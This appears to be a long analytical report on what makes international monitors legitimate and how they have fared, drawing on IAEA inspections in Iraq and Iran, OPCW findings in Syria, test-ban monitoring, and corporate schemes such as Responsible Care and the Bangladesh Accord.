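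Hurd's definition is also only about belief. A rule can be legitimate in this sense and still be unjust to everyone outside the group that believes in it. People with strong convictions about legitimacy may also break a law because it conflicts with those convictions. The argument therefore gives a good reason to want a monitor that people believe in, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether they should believe in it.

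### When a body deserves to be believed

Buchanan and Keohane try to supply that missing test for bodies such as the WTO, the IMF and the Security Council. They want a standard that people with different moral views could share, so they set it well below perfect justice. An institution that had to be fully just before anyone supported it would never get started, and progress towards justice depends on working institutions.

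Besides the consent of democratic states, they propose three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that people could not get without it. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
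- **Institutional integrity.** There must be no pattern of gross disparity between what it does and its own stated procedures and goals.

The UN's Oil-for-Food programme is an example of failed integrity. In the 1990s, it let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the UN's oversight bodies didn't follow the UN's accountability procedures.

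An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. In a bad enough situation, an institution might fail one criterion and still be legitimate because there is no better alternative.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because insiders control the information. Buchanan and Keohane propose using transparency as a proxy, since outsiders can easily notice when an institution won't answer questions about whether it follows its own rules. They compare this to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it, which gives the buyer good reason to suspect a problem even without knowing what it is.

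Narrow transparency gives usable information to those who currently hold an institution to account. Broad transparency also gives it to outsiders who may want to change who holds the institution to account or what they ask of it. The World Bank, for instance, was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The auditors under the September 2026 accord report to a committee of the company's own board, so they have at most narrow transparency.

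Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy suits a monitor fairly well, with some adjustment. Few monitors are in a position to commit serious injustices, so comparative benefit and integrity matter most. Broad transparency is harder for a monitor that has to keep the parties' secrets. But nearly everything Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to judge concerns the institution rather than the party it inspects, so the monitor can still publish its budget, its staff's conflicts of interest, its past errors and redacted reasons for each finding.

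### Who decides, how, and how well

Scholars often divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Output legitimacy comes from results. Input legitimacy comes from how an institution reaches its decisions, and it is useful to split this further into who has a say (input in the narrow sense) and how the process runs (procedural legitimacy). For a monitor, the three look like this:

| | What to ask | How it could fail |
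|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Do the parties under inspection, and the people a breach would hurt, have a say in the rules? | One government chooses the director and pays most of the budget |
| **Procedural** | Does the monitor apply one published method to everyone, hear the accused party and give reasons? | Inspectors visit the main donor's enemies more often than its friends |
| **Output** | Are the findings accurate, and early enough to be useful? | The report comes out after the cheat has already gained its advantage |

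Keohane argues that multilateral bodies can't earn legitimacy through results alone because they are not especially efficient. They depend on states for money and troops, respond slowly, and often leave the difficult work to a powerful member. People will follow their decisions only if they find the process more acceptable than the alternatives.

A monitor can establish its legitimacy slightly more easily than a body that makes rules, because it can build up a record of being right. A finding that a factory made nerve gas is true or false, and later evidence may settle it, whereas people can keep disagreeing about whether a trade rule is good. But a new monitor has no record, and many of its findings will never be clearly tested. Until it has a record, its legitimacy has to rest on who has a say in it and how it works.

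These sources of legitimacy can also conflict. Giving every party a seat improves input legitimacy but slows the body's work. A right of reply is fair to the accused, but it also gives a violator time to hide evidence.

### The case against

Suppose a government has clear satellite photographs of a serious breach. It could publish them tomorrow, but instead it takes them to a multilateral body where the offender's ally has a veto, several members have broken the same rule, and the next meeting is in two months. This has no obvious benefit for fairness or accuracy, and the delay could be dangerous.

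Keohane takes such objections seriously. The membership of the Security Council reflects the balance of power in 1945, and no principle of democracy or fairness explains why Britain and France have vetoes and India doesn't. During the Cold War, and over Rwanda and the Balkans in the 1990s, the Council deadlocked more often than it acted rashly. Vetoes can also keep old decisions in force. Sanctions on Iraq continued for years without majority support on the Council because the United States and Britain could veto their removal.

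Members' own records can also discredit a body. Libya chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2003, and the UN replaced the commission in 2006. A diverse membership may be informative when members disagree about the facts, but much less so when some want the body to fail.

It is easy to underestimate the harm vetoes do. Suppose five reviewers each recognise 80% of real breaches and wrongly see a breach in 20% of cases where there is none, and their errors are independent.

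| Votes needed for a finding | Real breaches found | Innocent parties wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity lets two-thirds of breaches through even when all five reviewers are honest. It also gives each reviewer a veto, so if one of them always protects an ally, the body will never find that ally in breach. If the reviewers all copy one powerful member, their five votes are no more reliable than one, and the false accusation rate goes back up to 20%.

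Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, notes that governments behave as though going to war without the Council's approval would harm them, which is odd if legitimacy comes from law or morality. Voeten argues that people look to the Council for political reassurance about a war's consequences, not for an independent judgement of whether the war is right. Council decisions help governments coordinate on which uses of American power they will tolerate, much as a famous landmark helps people find each other because everyone expects the others to go there. On this view, the Council's approval rests on an understanding among political elites, and the Council's unfairness does little to reduce the value of that approval.

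If Voeten is right, widespread acceptance of a body's verdicts is not evidence that the body deserves it. It would also be hard for a new monitor to earn acceptance through good procedure alone, because governments would have to expect other governments to rely on it. Thompson agrees that fairness explains little of the Council's influence, since the Council is not transparent, democratic or accountable, and its decisions are inconsistent. But Thompson thinks the Council's approval supplies credible information, whereas Voeten thinks it gives governments a point around which to coordinate.

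Keohane concludes that multilateral legitimacy is contingent. A legitimate body should include all valid interests, act decisively against severe threats, and use and revise its knowledge well. The UN gets mixed marks for inclusion and knowledge and does poorly on decisiveness. Keohane still prefers it to action by single states or small coalitions, which do worse on inclusion and knowledge. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, a closed process in Washington allowed groupthink, and a more diverse body would not have believed that Iraqis would welcome American conquerors as liberators. But his preference rests on a comparison with poor alternatives, and it would change if someone created a better one.

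Objections about vetoes and deadlock are strong against bodies that must vote before acting, but weaker against a monitor whose professional staff can publish findings without a vote. A deadlocked council may then fail to respond to a breach, but the breach is public knowledge. Member states can still interfere in other ways, because they control the monitor's budget, its mandate and often its access.

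### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

From March to June 1999, NATO, then an alliance of nineteen states, bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council hadn't authorised the campaign, and Russia and China would have vetoed any authorisation. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel of outside experts, concluded in 2000 that the campaign was illegal because the Council hadn't approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the campaign ended the oppression of most of Kosovo's people. This conclusion implies that legitimacy doesn't come only from a multilateral body's approval.

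*Legitimacy as an Assessment of Existing Legal Standards* (Ku, 2006) describes several reactions to this reasoning, including that of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. He asked critics of the Kosovo campaign to consider Rwanda instead, where the 1994 genocide killed hundreds of thousands of Tutsi. If a coalition had been ready to defend the Tutsi but the Security Council had refused or delayed its approval, he asked, should the coalition have stood by? His question is a strong reply to the view that the Council's approval is always necessary.

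The scholar Ramesh Thakur reported that many developing countries feared the UN Security Council was already bending too often to the will of the sole superpower. If it also authorised interventions against governments that objected, these countries would come to see the UN as a threat rather than a protection. They valued the requirement for Council approval partly because approval was hard to get.

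Four years later, on the eve of the Iraq war, the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote that the invasion might also turn out to be "illegal but legitimate". Her three conditions were that the coalition find weapons of mass destruction, that Iraqis welcome it, and that it return quickly to the UN. A year later she concluded that the invasion had been both illegal and illegitimate.

Slaughter's conditions show why the formula is a poor guide. All three depended on what happened after the invasion, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to invade. Until then, the states that wanted to act were also the ones deciding whether the exception applied. In Ku's reading, a gap between law and legitimacy can't last indefinitely. If an illegal act really is legitimate, that suggests the rule should change.

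Keohane suggests that a legitimate body needs a back-up procedure, so that it doesn't stop others from acting when it can't act itself. Keohane and Buchanan propose that states first seek approval from the Security Council. If only a veto blocks them, they could then seek it from perhaps two-thirds of a league of democracies. Similarly, a monitoring treaty could let a small group of states publish its own evidence when the monitor can't get access or agree on a finding, as long as the group also lets outside experts examine that evidence.

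Kosovo therefore suggests that a multilateral body isn't the only source of legitimacy, but it gives little support to the idea that states can certify themselves. The verdict in NATO's favour persuaded people partly because it came from a panel outside NATO, and in June 1999 the allies went back to the Security Council for authorisation of the peacekeeping force and administration that followed.

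### Does endorsement change people's minds?

UN involvement may explain part of the large difference in European support for the two Iraq wars, but the situations also differed in other ways. In October 1990, with the UN heavily involved, about 70% of Western Europeans supported intervention. In January 2003, only 19% of Europeans in an EOS Gallup survey did. In 1990 Iraq had just invaded and annexed Kuwait, while in 2003 the case for war rested on weapons that nobody had found.

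A 2003 survey in thirty European countries asked the same people about intervention with and without UN approval. A plurality thought the United States should intervene without approval in only one country, while pluralities in fifteen thought their own country should take part with approval. A separate Gallup International poll found no majority for supporting a war in 37 of 39 countries, but Thompson reports that the prospect of UN authorisation raised support by 30–50% in most EU countries and by 29% in India.

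These numbers probably overstate the effect. The two European questions differ in more than UN approval, since one is about American action and the other is about the respondent's own country. People also knew in January 2003 that approval was in doubt, so they could answer "only if the UN agrees" as a comfortable way to say no.

Experiments that randomly vary what people hear provide stronger evidence about causes. Research on American opinion, including work by Grieco and colleagues and by Tingley and Tomz, has found more support for joint military action than for unilateral action, especially when the Security Council endorses it. But Thompson calls the record on actual American interventions mixed, because Americans tend to rally behind their president either way and sometimes admire a president who acts alone. The effect may therefore be larger abroad, where people have less reason to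 trust the state making the claim.

Who controls the organisation also affects its legitimacy. Brutger's *At What Cost?* reports a survey experiment in which American liberals disliked hearing that the United States dominates international organisations, because this made the organisations seem less fair. These respondents were citizens of the dominant country, and people elsewhere would probably mind at least as much. In the Tunisian election experiment described earlier, the observers' technical reputation abroad mattered less than whether Tunisians thought them capable and unbiased.

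Most of this research is about war, and none of it tests whether people accept a monitor's finding that a company or state broke a promise. The Canadian poll comes closer to that question because it was about a disputed fact, but it was a single question about an American president whom many Canadians already distrusted.

People may also trust a body simply because their own country is on it. *A Seat at the Table* (Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse, 2024) argues that citizens come to see the UN more favourably when their country takes one of the Security Council's rotating seats, perhaps because they prefer organisations in which their country has influence. If so, rotating the seats on a monitor's board could make the monitor more widely accepted, even if its findings were no more accurate.

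## How have multilateral inspectors fared when states' compliance was in dispute?

Inspections can fail in three ways. The finding may be wrong, governments may refuse to believe it, or they may believe it but not change what they do. The disputes over Iraq, Syria, nuclear testing and Iran differed in all three respects.

Inspectors from the IAEA, which worked on two of these disputes, spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025 and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

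### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks on civilian nuclear material "safeguards". They have six steps:

1. Declaration. The state lists its nuclear facilities and material and sends the agency the design of each facility. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. The current rules require a state to send a design as soon as it decides to build. An older version let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
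2. Material accounting. The state reports how much material each facility holds, receives and ships. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should then have 550 kg. If a stocktaking finds 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That is unremarkable if measurement errors typically come to 2 kg, but somebody has to explain it if they typically come to 0.5 kg.
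3. Inspection. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and check that the building matches its design. They come more often when a state could turn the material into a bomb quickly. The agency's guidelines call for a check of highly enriched uranium every month, as Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) explains.
4. Seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits. They give the agency "continuity of knowledge", so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again each time.
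5. Wider access. Ordinary safeguards mostly cover places that the state has declared. A state that also applies the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, provides more information and lets inspectors into other locations. In 2020, Crisis Group noted, inspectors used this right to enter a site in Iran that the agency had specified and take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of uranium.
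6. Report. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors, made up of 35 states. The Board votes on whether to find the state in non-compliance. If it does, it reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The first four steps can show that no declared material is missing, but not that a state has no secret material elsewhere. The Additional Protocol is meant to fill that gap. Governments agreed on it in 1997, after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

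### Iraq, 2002–03

In 2002 the Bush administration said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That November the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC handled the rest. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning notes that UNMOVIC's inspectors worked as UN personnel, whereas those of the commission it replaced had served in their national capacities.

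Inspectors had less than four months, but UNMOVIC alone visited 411 sites. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large US-led team, searched the country without any Iraqi government to obstruct it and published its main report in 2004. The results compare as follows:

| US claim before the war | Inspectors by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The tubes were for rockets, and there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme | The nuclear programme had ended in 1991 |
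| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | The documents about a purchase from Niger were forgeries | No evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | No stockpile found, but Iraq could not account for many old weapons | No stockpile, only scattered munitions from before 1991 |
| Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories | The vehicles they found were for uses such as food testing | No evidence of mobile weapons laboratories |

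The IAEA's nuclear finding on Iraq was right. UNMOVIC never reached a firm finding on chemical and biological weapons. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for large quantities, but warned against concluding that they still existed. He said finishing the work would take months. UNMOVIC also found that Iraq had violated UN limits with a missile that could fly further than the permitted 150 km.

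The US government rejected the nuclear finding. Days before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was wrong. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, attributes the agency's damaged credibility in Washington to its earlier failure to uncover the full Iraqi programme and to political interest in an invasion.

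When inspectors have missed weapons before, it is reasonable to discount a report that they found nothing. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would miss them half the time. If they find nothing, the government should still be 82% sure. If it thinks they would miss them only one time in ten, its confidence should fall to 47%. But this reasoning can't excuse the claim about Niger, because the agency showed that the evidence for it was fake.

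Other governments were more willing to rely on the inspectors, and the United States, Britain and Spain gave up trying to win a second Security Council resolution. The inspections also led Iraq to destroy about 70 of the illegal missiles under supervision, but the United States still invaded on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors had left.

### Syria

Western governments accused the Syrian government of using chemical weapons in its civil war. Syria and its ally Russia denied it. In 2013, before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a UN investigation confirmed four attacks, including a massacre in Ghouta, near Damascus, but did not say who was responsible.

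Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of American air strikes. The OPCW and the UN then supervised the destruction of the weapons it declared, including about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was a large change in behaviour, but chemical attacks continued.

OPCW inspectors in Syria could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who, so in 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigation named a perpetrator in six of the eleven cases it examined, blaming the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two.

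One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The investigators never reached the town because it was too dangerous. But the earlier disarmament work had given them chemical data from Syria's stockpile, and they concluded that the sarin had most likely come from that stockpile. Russia said the investigation was unprofessional, partly because nobody had visited the site, and vetoed the renewal of its mandate later that year.

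No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks itself. It set up a new team, which published its first findings in April 2020. The Security Council veto therefore delayed this work by more than two years but did not prevent it.

The findings on chemical attacks in Syria are probably accurate. Two separately constituted teams blamed the government for most of the attacks they could attribute, and both also blamed Islamic State where the evidence pointed that way. In the most serious challenge, two former OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's conclusion that chlorine was used in an attack on Douma in 2018. Russia cited their leaked documents as proof of bias. The newer of the two teams examined the alternative explanations and in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force for the attack.

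States mostly accepted or rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria according to their alliances. Most members accepted them and suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, while Russia and Syria rejected them. There is little sign that naming the perpetrators changed the Syrian government's behaviour. Bashar al-Assad's government never completed its chemical weapons declaration, and a new government promised to eliminate what was left of the programme only after he fell in December 2024. The evidence may still be useful for prosecutions.

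### Monitoring a test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory commission has nevertheless built more than 300 of the 337 monitoring facilities the treaty calls for.

Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, a second kind of station detects sound in the oceans, and a third detects low-frequency sound in the air. Together they can locate an explosion and estimate its size. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear if enough gas leaks out and the wind carries it to a station.

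The commission sends the data to all signatories and leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, rather than issuing findings as the OPCW does. This makes its work harder to dismiss as political, because a government that doubts the commission's analysis can analyze the data itself.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than one kiloton, and a Canadian station picked up traces of radioactive gas about two weeks later. North Korea announced the tests itself, so there was little dispute over the accuracy or acceptance of the network's findings. But it kept testing despite Security Council sanctions.

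A harder case arose in February 2026, when US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but that it was designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller or well-muffled test could go undetected. The treaty allows on-site inspections in such disputes only once it is in force, so the commission could neither confirm the accusation nor rule it out.

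### Iran

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. Western governments and Israel have long suspected that it wants at least the option of building a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%, compared with roughly 90% for weapons. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors into the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra monitoring at €10.4 million a year.

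For the first three years of the 2015 nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its main limits. The other parties largely accepted these findings, but President Trump still withdrew the United States in 2018, mainly because he thought the terms were too weak. Iran began openly exceeding the limits in 2019.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, though inspections of declared facilities continued. It later removed the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). New cameras couldn't have restored it, because they would not show how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

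The June 2025 finding concerned older activities. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and had spent years asking for an explanation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) records that the Board asked for a full assessment in November 2024. The agency concluded that three of the four sites under investigation had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from that programme at the fourth site from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The agency also said it had no credible indication that such a programme was continuing.

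On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Iran replied in writing that it had found further signs that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. Sabotage is a poor explanation for a store of material and equipment that lasted nine years, though it could account for a few stray particles. The Board's finding looks sound as a judgement that Iran had failed to declare and explain its past activities, but the Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

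Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The Board passed another resolution against Iran in November, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day.

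Iran let inspectors into almost every undamaged facility at least once between the June strikes and February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, inspectors got into only the Bushehr power plant.

The agency's main worry is Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% when the first attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, as roughly enough for one bomb. If all of the stock was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen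 months.

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). It proposed that Iran let inspectors return in gradual steps. The following week, Grossi told the Board that Bushehr had been the only place inspected in the last quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

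The agency stated only that its inspectors don't know whether Iran has diverted uranium, which is not an accusation that it has. Iran's ambassador uses this distinction in Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, arguing that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" and so has no basis for a finding of non-compliance. But a state can also break a safeguards agreement by failing to declare material or to explain it, which is what the Board had found.

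Najafi's better argument is that war has made safe access impossible, and that the agency stopped inspections first. Grossi accepted in June 2026 that inspections are impossible during active bombing, "but there are many things that can be done", as TAG24's *US makes big nuclear demand of Iran in new UN draft resolution* reports. For example, Iran could have sent the written report on its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires. The danger is a good reason to keep inspectors out of a site under attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the uranium's location.

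The Board took fifteen months to report its finding to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the Board repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and, with Iran, said the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October, Russia and China also voted against putting the matter on the Security Council's agenda.

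The finding did not make Iran more cooperative. No one can tell whether it would have done so without the attacks, because they began within a day.

### Do inspections help powerful states prepare attacks?

Iran accuses the IAEA of giving its enemies a pretext. In June 2025 its foreign ministry called Grossi's reports "absolutely biased" and said that Israel had used the allegations to justify a war, according to Stickings (2025), in *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*. The timing helps Iran's case, since the war of 2026 also began a day after an IAEA report, about renewed activity near the bombed sites, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

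Grossi called the idea that his report had enabled an attack "absolutely absurd". Israel cited its own intelligence, and a campaign of that size can't be prepared overnight. The Board's vote may have affected when Israel attacked, or made the attack easier to defend in public, but it can't have been why Israel planned the attack. The agency based its February 2026 report of activity on commercial satellite images, which the United States and Israel could get without its help.

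RUSI accepts that the charge of politics at the Board has some merit. The United States and its European allies proposed the June 2025 resolution, and an earlier Board resolution had requested the report behind it. But RUSI separates the Board's vote from the technical work of the agency's staff, who have raised concerns about Iran under several directors general. It also acknowledges that the staff come from member states that have their own interests and fund the work. The agency's record in Iraq is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, because in 2003 the agency publicly contradicted the United States on the eve of the war.

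Iran also fears that inspections will give its enemies targets. IRIB News' *ایران* (2026) reproduces a note in which Iran complains that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, with no firm guarantee that it wouldn't use this for further attacks. Such fears have some basis, since the CIA penetrated the earlier inspection teams in Iraq. But rivals often know about important sites anyway. Western intelligence services had found Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Inspectors probably add most where satellites are least useful, such as in showing what is inside a building or how much uranium is in a tunnel.

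Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the agency must condemn the strikes before it asks for access, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, though the agency has no power to stop such attacks. On the day of the first strikes, he reminded the Board of resolutions under which attacks on nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

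Even if the agency is blameless, the attacks give other states a reason to avoid inspections. Iraq let inspectors in and they found no nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian facilities that were under safeguards. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked what guarantee his country had against further attacks "even if we cooperate", which RUSI considers a reasonable question. One answer would be to give facilities under safeguards special protection in international law. Governments that want to keep the option of striking a state close to building a bomb would probably resist this, and a state planning to build one could use the protection to shield its work.

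## Has outside monitoring changed how companies behave?

A company is in some ways easier to hold to a promise than a state is. It can sign a contract that courts or arbitrators will enforce, and its customers may leave if they learn that it broke its word. But it can quit a voluntary scheme or move its business to another country. Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to punish a rival can look like a cartel.

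Four schemes have tried to hold companies to shared commitments. Responsible Care is the US chemical industry's code on safety and the environment. The Bangladesh Accord is a contract between clothing brands and trade unions about factory safety. Better Work is a factory inspection programme that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, runs with the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses how well technology companies keep their promises on free expression and privacy.

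| | Responsible Care | Bangladesh Accord | Better Work | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the standard** | The industry's association | Brands and unions | Governments, through labour law and international standards | Companies, campaign groups, academics and investors |
| **Who inspects** | The companies, then also outside certifiers from 2005 | Independent engineers | The programme's own monitors | Assessors that each company picks from an approved list |
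| **What the public sees** | Who the members are | A report on each factory | Results by factory name, in some periods | A verdict and a summary |
| **What a breach costs** | Gentle pressure, and expulsion in theory | Arbitration for a brand, lost orders for a factory | Bad publicity, and perhaps lost orders | A corrective plan, then possible expulsion |
| **What studies found** | No clear gain | Effects of all the reforms together, including lost jobs | Faster improvement when results carried names | No comparison with non-members |

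### A code that companies checked themselves

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, so careless companies hurt the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's main association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

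The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a company for falling short.

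King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference, using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its total was above or below the amount they predicted for its size and line of business.

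The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, in effect comparing each company with itself in other years. That test is weak here because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Together, the results are decent evidence that the code didn't speed up improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

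The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but most of the acceleration in reductions after 1990 happened outside the scheme. Non-members' annual reductions grew by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. Without that comparison, the association could easily have credited its code for the decline. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention to the companies that hadn't signed it. Membership made it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart, which benefited those with the worst records.

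They proposed that a scheme like this needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Their example was the US nuclear industry, whose own inspection body could turn to a government regulator. The inspection body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical association used outsiders only for inspection, requiring every member to get third-party certification from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

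A null result could mean that the effect was too small to detect, particularly for accidents, which are rare. But certification could also plausibly fail. If a code requires a company to have a pollution programme, certifiers check whether it has one. Even if they check perfectly, the company could go on polluting as before.

### A contract after a disaster

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The workers had left the building earlier because of safety fears, but the owner declared it safe and told them to come back. One manufacturer threatened to withhold a month's wages from anyone who stayed away, according to Labor Notes' *Bangladesh Accord Gets a Lifeline While Workers Organize Wildcat Strikes*.

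Western brands, global unions and Bangladeshi union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands, and the Accord published their reports. The brands promised to ensure that factories made the necessary repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused. If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

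The Accord bound the brands that signed it and provided for inspections of the factories that supplied them. The factories hadn't signed it, but they couldn't easily ignore it because the brands were their customers. The brands had a reason to keep up the pressure even after press coverage faded, since the unions could hold them to the contract.

Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* reports on more than 1,600 supplier factories with over two million workers. Engineers found more than 140,000 safety violations, or nearly 90 per factory, and the Consortium says that factories have eliminated most of them. The Consortium is a labour-rights group that favours binding agreements, so it is not a neutral source. Its figures count a blocked fire exit and a weak column as one violation each, although the column could kill everyone in the building.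 Still, building repairs are easier to confirm than most corporate promises because an engineer can reinspect the building.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the Accord. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, note that Bangladesh also raised its minimum wage after the disaster, and that Western retailers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. Another 29 buyers ran a separate safety programme, the Alliance. Bossavie and colleagues compare garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries that had followed a similar path before 2013. They write in their VoxEU summary that this measures the net effect of all the reforms. The comparison can't isolate any one reform, because they all affected the same workers at about the same time.

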